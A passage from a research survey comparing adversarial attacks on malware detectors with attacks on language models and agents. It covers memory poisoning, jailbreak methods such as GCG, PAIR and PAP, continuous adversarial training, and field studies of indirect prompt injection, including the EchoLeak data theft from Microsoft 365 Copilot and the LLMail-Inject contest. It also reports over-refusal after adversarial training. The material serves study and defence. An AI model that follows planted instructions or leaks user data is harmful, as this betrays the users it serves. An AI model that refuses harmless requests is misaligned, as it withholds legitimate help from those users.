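Some systems also compare new entries with existing ones and resolve contradictions. This was the most effective of the eight defences that Zang and colleagues tried against their own attack, cutting its success rate from 67–73% to 41–48%. Filters that look for injected instructions are less dependable, because a false statement need not contain an instruction. PromptArmor, a filter based on a large language model, caught 84% of Dash and colleagues' planted texts that had recognizable signs of an attack, such as explicit commands, but only 43% of those that didn't.

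The memory system's own changes to an entry resemble side-effect features. The system may reword an entry that an attacker wrote to be easy to retrieve, making it rank lower, as in the drop from 93.1% to 77.9%. The stages also interfere with each other. When Zang and colleagues applied the four attacks' own methods for making text easier to retrieve, the share of text that got into memory with its meaning intact fell from 59.4% to 47.3%.

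The comparison has limits, however. In malware, the attacker's own changes cause the side effects, so the attacker can build the program, extract its features and check for side effects before sending it. In memory poisoning, the victim's software makes the changes after delivery. The attacker can practise on a similar system but can't inspect the entry that the victim's agent stores, or the other entries it will compete with.

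Rewriting can also help the attacker, whereas removing unused code from malware rarely does. Yang and colleagues warn that a memory system can rewrite text from a stranger's email so that it looks like the user's own preference. The agent may then trust the entry more than it would have trusted the email.

A malware detector also preprocesses its input once, before the verdict, whereas an agent's memory keeps changing after the attack. If an agent retrieves and follows a planted instruction, the record of that session also goes into memory and may repeat the instruction. In the MemoryDojo runs with A-MEM, about 40% of the later sessions that retrieved the instruction got it at least partly from entries that the system had created or rewritten after the original insertion. Deleting the first entry would not have removed the instruction from those memories.

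## Does training against unrealizable attacks protect against realizable ones?

Unrealizable attacks may still be useful for training defenses, even though they are a poor measure of danger. Adversarial training needs many attacks, and feature-space attacks take little computation to generate. If a model trained to resist them also resists realizable attacks, defenders can skip the slow work of modifying programs, traffic or text.

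This formula combines the inner and outer steps of adversarial training:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L measures how wrong the model is about the correct label y, and S is the set of changes the training attack may make. In a simpler version, adversarial retraining, the defender attacks a finished model, adds the resulting examples to the training data and trains again. In both versions the defender chooses S, which need not match the changes real attackers can make.

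Realistic attacks can take far longer to run than unrealistic ones. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that projected gradient descent (PGD) took 0.002 seconds to alter the feature vector of a Windows program, while an attack that modified the program itself took 45.3 seconds, more than 22,000 times as long. For text, the realistic attacks took only about four to five times as long as the unrealistic one. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) estimated that training one malware detector on programs they had actually modified and rerun would take about seven years on their equipment.

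### PDF malware and conserved features

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, tested this question on four detectors of malicious PDF files. SL2013 and Hidost use a document's structure, with one yes-or-no feature for each common chain of references between its parts. The two versions of PDFRate use content and metadata, such as keyword counts and file size. One version uses the numeric values, and the other records only whether each value is zero.

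The real attack was EvadeML, by Xu, Qi and Evans, which inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a file and checks the result in a sandbox. Tong and colleagues retrained each detector on a feature-space attack and, if the detector was vulnerable to EvadeML, separately on EvadeML. They then ran EvadeML on 100 malicious files held out of training. The table shows the share of these files for which EvadeML failed.

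| Detector | Before retraining | Feature-space attack | Feature-space attack with conserved features | EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numbers | 2% | 100% | Not applicable | 96% |
| PDFRate, yes or no | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

Plain feature-space training was enough for PDFRate but left a large gap for the two structural detectors. Tong and colleagues closed most of it with conserved features, which are features that an attacker can't change on their own without breaking the malicious function. They found 8 among SL2013's 6,087 features and 7 among Hidost's 961. They then held these features constant in the training attack:

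minimize f(x) + λ·c(x_M, x), subject to xᵢ = x_M,ᵢ for every conserved feature i

The constraint is the only new part of this formula. Here x_M is the original malicious vector, f is the detector's score, c is the distance from x_M, and λ sets how much that distance matters.

The constraint probably helps by keeping the attack from removing features that the malware needs. Suppose a detector's best evidence is a script that the malware can't work without. An unconstrained attack can delete the script from the feature vector. When the defender labels the result malicious and retrains, the detector learns to rely less on the script, even though a real attacker has to leave it in place.

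Conserved features are much less useful on their own. A version of SL2013 that used only its 8 conserved features stopped EvadeML every time, but at a 4% false positive rate it missed 11% of ordinary malware. Conserved features are also hard to identify by other means. A standard statistical method for choosing 8 informative features found only 3 of the conserved ones. Protecting just the JavaScript-related features, as an expert might, raised SL2013's robustness to 100% but Hidost's only to 53%.

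Tong and colleagues then tested the detectors against other attacks. MalGAN, which uses neural networks to choose features to add, beat most of the EvadeML-trained detectors every time but never beat a detector trained in feature space with conserved features. MalGAN produced only feature vectors, but the researchers count it as realizable because an attacker could add the matching objects to a file. They also wrote an attack that exploits a flaw in PDFRate's feature extraction. The EvadeML-trained version of PDFRate stopped this attack 30% of the time, while the versions trained in feature space stopped it at least 98% of the time.

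Another attack, which puts malicious code into harmless files, still evaded the structural detectors in some cases because they record only common structures. Retraining can't fully fix this because the model never receives some of the evidence.

### Text, botnets and Windows malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked the same question in three fields. For text, they trained small language models to classify film reviews, tweets and news. DeepWordBug, an attack that takes little compute, misspells words, while TextFooler, the realistic attack, replaces them with supposed synonyms. For botnets (networks of hijacked computers), they compared PGD with FENCE. All of FENCE's vectors satisfied the known rules of the traffic data, and none of PGD's did. For Windows malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which modifies programs and runs them in a sandbox.

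The table shows how often each model classified the realistic attack correctly. The cheap attack in the malware row is PGD.

| Task | Before training | Trained on cheap attack | Trained on realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

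To explain the differences, the researchers compared the directions in which the attacks moved each example, using a similarity score where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The score was between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnets and about 0.9 for text, but only 0.39 for malware. On botnet traffic, PGD and FENCE also changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from one port. On malware, AIMED moved examples much further than the attacks that need little compute, and it changed many features that some of those attacks did not change.

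Training on examples that satisfied feature-space constraints did not help with malware. The researchers also trained the detector on vectors from MoEvA2, a genetic search, and all of these vectors satisfied the constraints derived from the file format. The detector then classified 75.8% of AIMED's programs correctly, slightly fewer than before this training. MoEvA2 had changed mainly byte frequencies, probably because the constraints on them were easiest to satisfy. Training examples can therefore satisfy the constraints without helping the model resist the attack it will face.

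Each of these comparisons has a weakness. DeepWordBug is realizable in the sense used here, because anyone can post a misspelled film review, but a spelling checker would undo most of its changes. TextFooler is less realistic than it seems, since most of its successes disappeared when Morris and colleagues applied stricter checks on meaning and grammar. FENCE produces consistent feature vectors, but nobody in the study turned them into traffic.

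The malware result may also understate how much training on attacks that take little compute can help. The detector was a random forest, which has no gradient, so the researchers calculated PGD's changes on a separate neural network. They also kept the changes very small. Increasing the number of examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference, and they concluded that if unrealistic examples don't help in small numbers, adding more won't help. But they didn't show what larger changes to each example would do.

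### Training only on changes a program can make

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues studied a component of a widely used commercial antivirus product. The component reads a report of what a program did in a sandbox, including the files it opened and the commands it ran. Their attacker was a program that learned by trial and error which report entries to add or replace. It couldn't remove entries, because that would require rewriting the malware's source code. It also couldn't replace the system functions that the malware loads.

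For 15 rounds, they alternated between attacking the detector and retraining it. They then trained a new attacker from scratch, because the old one might have missed weaknesses that appeared during those rounds. The table shows the new attacker's success rate.

| Training | Up to 1,000 changes | Up to 2,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 80.2% |
| Gradient-based changes | 72.2% | 71.8% |
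| Changes a program can make | 0.0% | 1.6% |

Accuracy on unaltered reports stayed at about 99%. The results differed sharply from those of gradient-based training, but the attacker in the final test could make the same kinds of changes as the attacker used for training, so the test did not cover attackers who find other kinds. To save time, the researchers also edited the reports instead of the programs, and checked on only a handful of programs that real modifications would have the same effect.

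The theorem supporting the method is that a model withstands attacks with probability p exactly when the best possible attacker succeeds with probability 1 − p. This is true almost by definition. In practice, it is hard to know whether the trained attacker is the best possible one, and a failed search can't prove that it is.

### When training on real attacks protects too narrowly

The results on Android are less clear. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, trained more than 1,000 models and tested them against two realistic attacks: Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, which uses full knowledge of the detector, and EvadeDroid, which uses none. Their scores count only the robustness that adversarial training added, because some detectors resist a given attack fairly well without it.

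A neural network with Drebin's features scored 63.6% against Pierazzi and colleagues' attack after training on that attack, but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. When trained instead on JSMA, an image attack that Grosse and colleagues had adapted for Android, the network scored 59.3% against Pierazzi and colleagues' attack and 48.4% against EvadeDroid. The researchers did not check that any app could match the feature vectors JSMA produced. Training on the unrealizable attack therefore protected the network nearly as well against the first attack and far better against the second.

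With RAMDA, a much smaller set of features, the order changed. Training on EvadeDroid scored 86.0% against Pierazzi and colleagues' attack and 84.8% against EvadeDroid itself, while training on JSMA scored 51.2% and 65.4% under the same limit on changes. Bostani and colleagues' explanation, similar to Dyrmishi and colleagues', is that training works when it alters the features that attackers alter, and that a realistic attack is more likely to reach most of those features in a small feature space.

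The loss of ordinary accuracy depended mainly on the type of model. Bostani and colleagues measured it with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On Drebin's features, PGD training cut a linear detector's F1 score from 86.1% to 72.6%, whereas training on Pierazzi and colleagues' attack cut it only to 85.1%. Neither method lowered the neural network's score. They suspect that impossible vectors force a simple model to move its boundary into regions that matter for ordinary apps.

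They also disagree with Dyrmishi and colleagues about the effect of quantity, since their neural networks often became more robust when a larger share of the training malware was adversarial. Replacing real app modifications with precomputed feature changes cut the time to generate each realistic example from over 200 seconds to about one, but one pass through the training data could still take 15 hours.

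The 2025 journal version of Pierazzi and colleagues' paper adds adversarial-training experiments on their own detectors under several scenarios. They still consider evasive malware offered as a service to be a realistic threat.

### Training language models on altered embeddings

Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation for language models, because finding an attack in text means searching over words or tokens for each training example. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) therefore attacked the embeddings instead, which takes orders of magnitude less computation. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), trains a model to resist altered embeddings of harmful requests, and also trains it on ordinary material so that it stays useful. They found that the protection can extend to attacks in text, even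 though the altered embeddings generally match no text.

*MIXAT* (2025) tested how far this protection extends. It sent each of 40 harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset plainly and with six attack methods, and counted a request as successful if any version got a harmful answer. This is stricter than averaging over attacks and reflects that an attacker can try all of them.

On Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, CAT cut the success rate of GCG, the token-search attack, from 85% to 12.5%. It cut the success rate of PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, only from 97.5% to 55%. A likely reason is that CAT searches only a small region around the original request's embeddings, and a thoroughly reworded request lies outside it.

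Training on real text had the opposite weakness. An older method, R2D2, trains on GCG's output, and GCG never succeeded against the Zephyr model trained this way. But PAP, which rewrites requests using persuasion techniques, succeeded 65% of the time. A model trained on PAP's rewritings stopped nearly all PAP attacks, but GCG succeeded against it 55% of the time.

The new method, MixAT, combines the two. It often rewrites a harmful request with PAP first and then alters the embeddings of the result:

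S(x) = { x′ + δ : x′ is a rewriting of x, and the size of δ is at most ε }

In the other half of the training batches, on average, it alters the original request's embeddings, as CAT does. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded.

| Model | No added training | Embeddings only (CAT) | Rewritten text only | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 15.0% |
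| Llama3-8B | 90.0% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% |

With 40 requests, each one is worth 2.5 percentage points, so small differences mean little. (The paper's text gives 12.5% for MixAT on Zephyr.) The large differences are convincing, and greater variety alone does not explain them. A version that trained on rewritings and altered embeddings separately reached 22.5% on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama, worse than training on rewritings whose embeddings had been altered.

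The researchers also had to generate new attacks as the model changed during training. When they generated all of them in advance on the original model, the rate on Llama rose from 25% to 52.5%. Tong and colleagues saw something similar with SL2013, where EvadeML kept finding new evasive files for the first several rounds of retraining.

The MixAT paper estimates that training Zephyr with its method costs about $11, compared with $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2. Adding GCG attacks to a tenth of the examples halved the overall attack success rate on Zephyr, from 15.0% to 7.5%, but raised the cost to about $80.

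The loss of usefulness is harder to dismiss. XSTest consists of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as questions that use violent words in an innocent sense. The original models answered at least 98% of them. After MixAT training, Zephyr answered 74%, but the other three models answered only 40% to 47%, and CAT's results were similarly poor. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most about two points. Conversation scores fell more, from 85.3% to 62.3% on Qwen2.5-14B. Some of the protection therefore probably comes from refusing anything that looks suspicious.

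*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) tries to explain why training on altered embeddings helps at all. It analyses a simplified transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and derives a bound on the model's error under attacks on the prompt. The bound falls as the permitted change to the embeddings grows. The researchers used the theory to design a modified version of CAT and tested it on six language models against six attacks. The theory gives a reason to expect some protection, but the results with PAIR show how much real text the training can fail to protect against.

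*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from Fu and colleagues that training on short adversarial token suffixes protects against much longer ones, up to a length that grows as the square of the training length. If so, defenders can reduce computation by training on weaker versions of a real attack, without switching to attacks that can't be written as text. Computation was still a concern in July 2026, when *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* described attacks on embeddings and inner layers as ways to avoid the heavy computation of searching for prompts.

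### When cheap attacks cover the real ones

By Pierazzi and colleagues' first theorem, if S contains every change that a real attacker can cause, a model that resists everything in S also resists every real attack. Training doesn't produce such a model, because the inner search finds only some of the damaging changes and the model may not learn to resist even those.

The experiments suggest that the coverage can fail in two ways. S may be too small, as with CAT and reworded requests. Or S may include so many impossible changes that the search keeps finding those, as seems to have happened with SL2013 and Hidost before Tong and colleagues held the conserved features constant. Enlarging S to solve the first problem can worsen the second.

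Training on realizable attacks can also leave gaps in coverage, because it usually uses one attack at a time. Detectors trained on EvadeML failed against MalGAN, the Drebin network trained on Pierazzi and colleagues' attack failed against EvadeDroid, and the model trained on GCG failed against PAP. There are exceptions, such as training on TextFooler, which also protected text classifiers against another synonym attack. But a realizable attack can represent only a small part of what attackers might do, and an attack that takes less compute but explores a wider range of changes sometimes covers more.

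In both fields, the best results came from a search that takes little compute but is tied to realizable attacks. Tong and colleagues limited which features the search could change, while MixAT started the search from examples of real attacks. Limiting the features suits software, because malware needs some of them to work. A harmful request has few parts that an attacker must keep word for word, so examples of real attacks may be a better guide there than a list of fixed features.

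An attacker who runs an open-weight model can alter its embeddings directly, so training on altered embeddings addresses a real danger in that case. However, CAT and MixAT limit the size of the changes they train on, and this attacker can make larger ones. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* questions whether anyone can protect open models against such attacks, given that robustness to continuous changes had remained unsolved for a decade.

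### Chat models and agents

The language-model results above come from chat models that receive a harmful request and should refuse it. None of the experiments involved tools, memory or indirect prompt injection. Many injected instructions would be harmless if they came from the user. Training a model to recognize harmful requests doesn't teach it to distinguish the user's instructions from someone else's, so MixAT's low attack success rates are weak evidence about agents. Excessive refusal could also do more harm in agents, because an agent that refuses one legitimate step may fail to finish the whole task.

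## What do attackers outside the laboratory do, and should tests be limited to it?

In nearly all experiments so far, researchers played the attacker. Evidence about real attackers is harder to get. For detectors, it comes mainly from companies that let researchers look inside their systems, and for agents, mainly from searches of the public web. Most attacks found in either place were simple, but researchers disagree about whether tests should assume that attacks will stay simple.

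### Evidence from working detectors

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) draws on the experience of academics, including Pierazzi, and of security staff at companies such as Meta and Norton. The team first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found 2 results for "evasion" and 6 for "adversarial machine learning". These low counts are weak evidence that such attacks are rare, since a company may not notice that an attack got past its detector, or may not report it.

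They then examined a commercial phishing-page detector, which uses several image classifiers to check logos, login forms and general appearance. In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent 9,174 to human analysts because it was uncertain about them. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these, stopping when they had found 100 that could be deliberate attempts to confuse the model. The rest were merely unlike the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

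The 100 pages relied on simple tricks. The company name appeared in an altered style on 25 of them, the logo was blurry on 23, and 20 used cropping. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to stop software from reading the text in an image. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the pages were unlikely to have been made with gradient calculations, though they acknowledge that nobody can tell for certain from the finished page. On the question of whether real attackers compute gradients, their answer in a 2023 talk was still "We cannot prove it (yet)".

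The sample also limits the conclusion, because all 100 pages came from cases where the detector was uncertain. Any attack page that the detector confidently classified as harmless would not have reached the analysts, so the sample may leave out the most successful attacks.

Facebook's four layers of defence against spam show why fooling a model may not be enough. The first layer looks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual patterns of activity, while the fourth examines the content itself. The classifiers that research papers usually attack are in the fourth layer. An altered image that would fool them is useless to a spammer whose account the second layer has already blocked. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and may get different responses to the same post.

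A contest held in 2021 gave attackers much better feedback. Participants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but evaded seven detectors, which returned a score for every page submitted. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners, a team of two, used 320 queries and finished on day 42, the final day, though this overstates their work because they had waited to see how others did. The third-placed participant worked alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth-placed team sent 9,982 queries, probably with automation that took little human effort. The ranking by queries is clearly a poor measure of how much time and skill an attack takes.

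There is even less evidence on network detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work by Apruzzese for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection, and adds no observations of its own. It describes the most practical attack as blind changes to traffic, which need no queries or knowledge of the model.

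### Instructions planted on the web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) report the largest public measurement of attacks on agents in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so the researchers checked the 27,860 matches and kept 12,075. These were on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387.

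The table shows what the instructions were for. The categories overlap, because one instruction can have several purposes.

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce junk | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is a bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the system's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
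| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Many of the people who write these injections are defending their own content against automated collection, and hardly any are trying to obtain secrets. Their instructions vary little. Only 54 templates account for 95% of them, and 99% simply tell the model to do something other than its task. The researchers found some of the pages in an archive from a year earlier, and 65.8% of those already contained an injection.

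In the Common Crawl data, site operators wrote 80.6% of the instructions. Another 17.6% were in material such as job postings on someone else's platform, and only 1.8% were in comments and other user contributions. *WASP*, a laboratory test of web agents, allowed its attacker only posts and comments, because someone who controls a whole page can often do harm without hijacking an agent. Most of the people who wrote instructions in the field data do control the whole page, but many of them want things that this control doesn't give them, such as keeping AI systems from reusing their content.

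The count could be too low or too high. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) points out that a search for known phrases finds only those phrases. Khodayari and colleagues call their result a lower bound, since they may have missed instructions that were disguised, written in other languages or placed on pages behind a login. But they also accepted every match in an HTTP header as genuine without further checks. Headers are technical information that a server sends ahead of the page, and they contained 51% of the confirmed instructions.

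An instruction in a header also has to reach the agent. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different instructions and asked 13 language models to summarize the pages that contained them, with the pages supplied in four formats. Only one of the formats, the server's complete response, includes headers. An instruction in a header never reaches an agent that receives only the page's text, however persuasive the instruction might be.

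Across all 5,200 runs, the models followed the planted instruction about 1.6% of the time. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when software had stripped the page to plain text, and it reached 8.0% for small models. With the page's markup left in, the rate was 1.1%. Markup can show that a passage is hidden from visitors, as most of these instructions were, and stripping it removes that clue. Preprocessing therefore helped the attacker here, although part of the difference comes from models that failed to produce a usable answer. This happened in 20.3% of runs with markup and 0.7% with plain text, mainly because the longer input didn't fit. The test involved no tools, so it measured whether a model would follow an instruction, not whether an agent would do damage.

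### What security companies report

Google published a similar search in April 2026. It looked for known phrases in a collection of 2–3 billion crawled pages per month, which excluded social media. Its Gemini model then classified the results, and people checked them. In the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google describes mostly pranks and experiments by individual site authors, who had not copied the advanced methods in recent research. Some pages tried to make an assistant delete the files on its user's computer, but Google thought they were unlikely to succeed.

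Google also found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. As Khodayari and colleagues note, Google's report gives no estimate of how common injections are, so the increase could be from a very small number. Three months is also too short to establish a trend.

The security company Palo Alto Networks used data its own systems collected on the internet instead of searching an archive, and found more elaborate attacks. The title page of *Fooling AI Agents*, by the company's research team Unit 42, describes attackers using hidden web content for "high-impact fraud". According to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, the team documented 22 techniques on live websites. Some of the instructions were disguised or appeared only when the page ran, so a search for fixed phrases in stored pages would tend to miss them. Attacks on the web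 may therefore seem simple partly because of how researchers look for them.

### EchoLeak and a public contest

A search of public pages also can't find injections in email, private documents or an agent's memory. EchoLeak, a flaw reported in 2025, shows what is possible there. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Damianakis and Psounis list it among the working exploits that vendors have confirmed, and describe it as "zero-click" data theft, meaning that the victim didn't have to click on anything. The attacker needed only a way to get text to the assistant. An outsider would have had no access to the model's internals, because Copilot is a hosted service.

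Many laboratory attacks have stricter requirements than these. Data theft accounts for 13 of the 15,387 instructions found on the web, yet it was possible in a widely used product. But a confirmed flaw doesn't show that criminals exploited it, and a single case doesn't show how common such flaws are.

LLMail-Inject, a public contest whose results appeared in 2025, comes closer to showing what motivated people do. Participants sent emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it call a tool without the user's permission. For an attack to succeed, the assistant had to retrieve the email from among others, the text had to get past the defences, and the model had to make the right tool call with the right details. The organizers varied the model, the defences and the retrieval method. Participants saw results and could change their approach, as real attackers sometimes can.

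The contest drew 839 participants and 208,095 different submissions, or about 248 per person. The success rate of about 2% that Damianakis and Psounis reported covers these submissions and those from a second contest. It is measured over the whole chain, so it doesn't separate emails that the assistant never retrieved from those that a defence caught or the model ignored. A 2% rate also doesn't mean that the assistant was safe, because someone who sends 248 messages would succeed about five times on average, although the successes were surely not spread that evenly.

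The contestants also favoured methods that common benchmarks rarely include, as Damianakis and Psounis found when they sorted injections by how they work on the model. A benchmark made from existing collections of attacks can therefore underrepresent the methods motivated people use, even when it gives attackers realistic access.

### How research on agents compares

Wang and colleagues, who found the shift from white-box attacks on bare models to black-box attacks on agents, reviewed 78 papers published up to October 2025. Of the 37 papers about attacks, 20 deal with indirect injection. In 23 of the 37, people or language models wrote the attack text without a systematic search, and the other 14 used automated optimization. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a broader review of 274 papers, also reports that most attacks on agents succeed without access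 to the model's internals.

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found that 63% experimented on images, only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion, and 20% tested a real system. The typical attacker in those papers was more sophisticated than real attackers.

Wang and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint about research on agents. They argue that researchers still test defences mainly against fixed, handwritten templates, although automated attacks exist, and that this can give a false sense of security. The templates resemble the injections Khodayari and colleagues found on the web, so a defence that blocks them would stop most of today's known web injections, but it might still fail against an LLMail-Inject contestant.

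Realism also depends on the user's task. Most benchmarks describe the whole task in the user's prompt, so a defence can score well by making the agent ignore everything it reads elsewhere. In practice, an agent may have to follow a configuration file or choose its next step based on what a web page contains. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark with such tasks, tested eight defences on it, and found that none was trustworthy, useful and fast at once.

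### The case for testing what attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that tests should reflect what attackers have to gain and what an attack would cost them. In their view, an attack matters if it is likely and does damage, and a defence is worth buying if it costs less than the damage it prevents. Gilmer and colleagues had also tried to relate research on adversarial attacks to real-world threats in 2018, although mostly for image recognition.

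Suppose a successful attack would cost a company $1 million and has a 1% chance of happening in a given year (invented numbers). The expected loss is $10,000 a year, so a defence that costs $30,000 a year isn't worth buying, even if it works perfectly. Money spent defending against an unlikely attack also can't be spent on likelier ones. The head of AI at Sophos, an antivirus company, similarly wrote that attackers need far more resources to build a tool that produces varied attacks without recognizable traces than to do the mathematical optimization.

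Attackers may also have easier options than attacking the model. Schneier (2023), in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, compares machine learning with cryptography, where finding a software flaw is much easier than breaking the mathematics. Someone who wants to steal a model, for example, may do better to break into the computer that stores it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks on machine learning and finds that many were demonstrations by academics, with no clear reason for anyone else to repeat them.

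Schneier's comparison fits detectors better than agents. Writing an instruction on a web page takes less skill than finding a software flaw, so with an agent, attacking the model may be the easier option.

### The case for assuming a stronger attacker

Other researchers hold that a defence should survive an attacker who knows how it works. They borrow the principle from cryptography, where a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Designs leak, and an attacker can sometimes buy the same product and study it. Attackers' past behaviour is also a weak guide to what they will do later if they have not yet had much reason to try. Defences that looked strong against fixed attacks have failed against attackers who adapted to them.

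How much a filter's occasional failures matter depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. The software developer Simon Willison considers a filter that catches 99% of injections practically worthless, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1% and needs only one success to steal private data. If an attacker sends 100 different messages and each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A message that gets through must still influence the agent, and a system that blocks senders after a few failed attempts would lower the chance of one getting through. By contrast, a spam filter that stops 99% of spam would be very useful, since one message that gets through does little harm.

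*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the observation that real attackers don't compute gradients. It argues that an attacker could make random changes, see how the detector responds and keep the changes that work best, so a gradient-based test may still be informative about attackers who never use a gradient. The paper assumes the two approaches are equivalent without demonstrating it, and a random search still needs the detector's response. But Hofer and colleagues' tests on agents support the general idea, since random token choices did at least as well as gradient-guided ones.

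The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may study attackers with perfect knowledge, and object mainly to treating the results as a company's list of priorities. They also warn against tests that give the attacker almost no access and then assume a very elaborate strategy when a simpler one would work as well. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes from inside a company that has to set such priorities, yet describes injection as a problem that can't be solved once and then set aside.

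### Limits of access and limits of effort

Much of the dispute becomes easier to settle if tests separate limits of access from limits of effort. The system sets the limits of access. For example, a stranger can email an assistant's user but can't edit the system prompt, and an intruder usually doesn't see a network detector's verdict. Limits of effort depend on whether the attacker has the time, money and skill to find an attack that works. Field observations mix the two, because a phisher who blurs a logo may have no way to calculate a better change, or may not need one.

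Better AI tools reduce the effort an attack takes without giving the attacker more access. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, attackers who didn't know the user's task succeeded about four times as often against Qwen3-4B when GPT-5 wrote the text instead of GPT-5-mini, although they could reach the same part of the agent's input in both cases. Google expects the same development outside the laboratory and, according to daily.dev's summary, warns that automation will make attacks cheaper, more frequent and more sophisticated. In the earlier example, if cheaper attacks raised the yearly chance of a loss from 1% to 10%, the expected loss would rise to $100,000 and the $30,000 defence would pay for itself.

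The web data up to February 2026 show little sign of more sophisticated attacks. But limiting the attacker in a test to today's templates means assuming that this will last, and an agent's operator cannot control whether it does.

The operator controls much of the attacker's access. A realistic test of an email assistant would let the attacker send messages, forbid changes to the system prompt and to other people's emails, and give the same feedback a real sender would get. Within those limits, it would let the attacker search for attacks as hard as the tester's resources allow. The results would go out of date when the operator connects a new tool or turns on memory, because either change gives outsiders a new way to reach the agent.

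Some limits affect both an attacker's access and the effort an attack takes. Facebook's first layer makes it hard to send many automated queries in a short time. An attacker with a better language model can write better attempts but still can't send more of them, so this limit on access also keeps the attack laborious. A secret design gives less protection, because an attacker may be able to reconstruct it from a similar product, and better tools make that easier.
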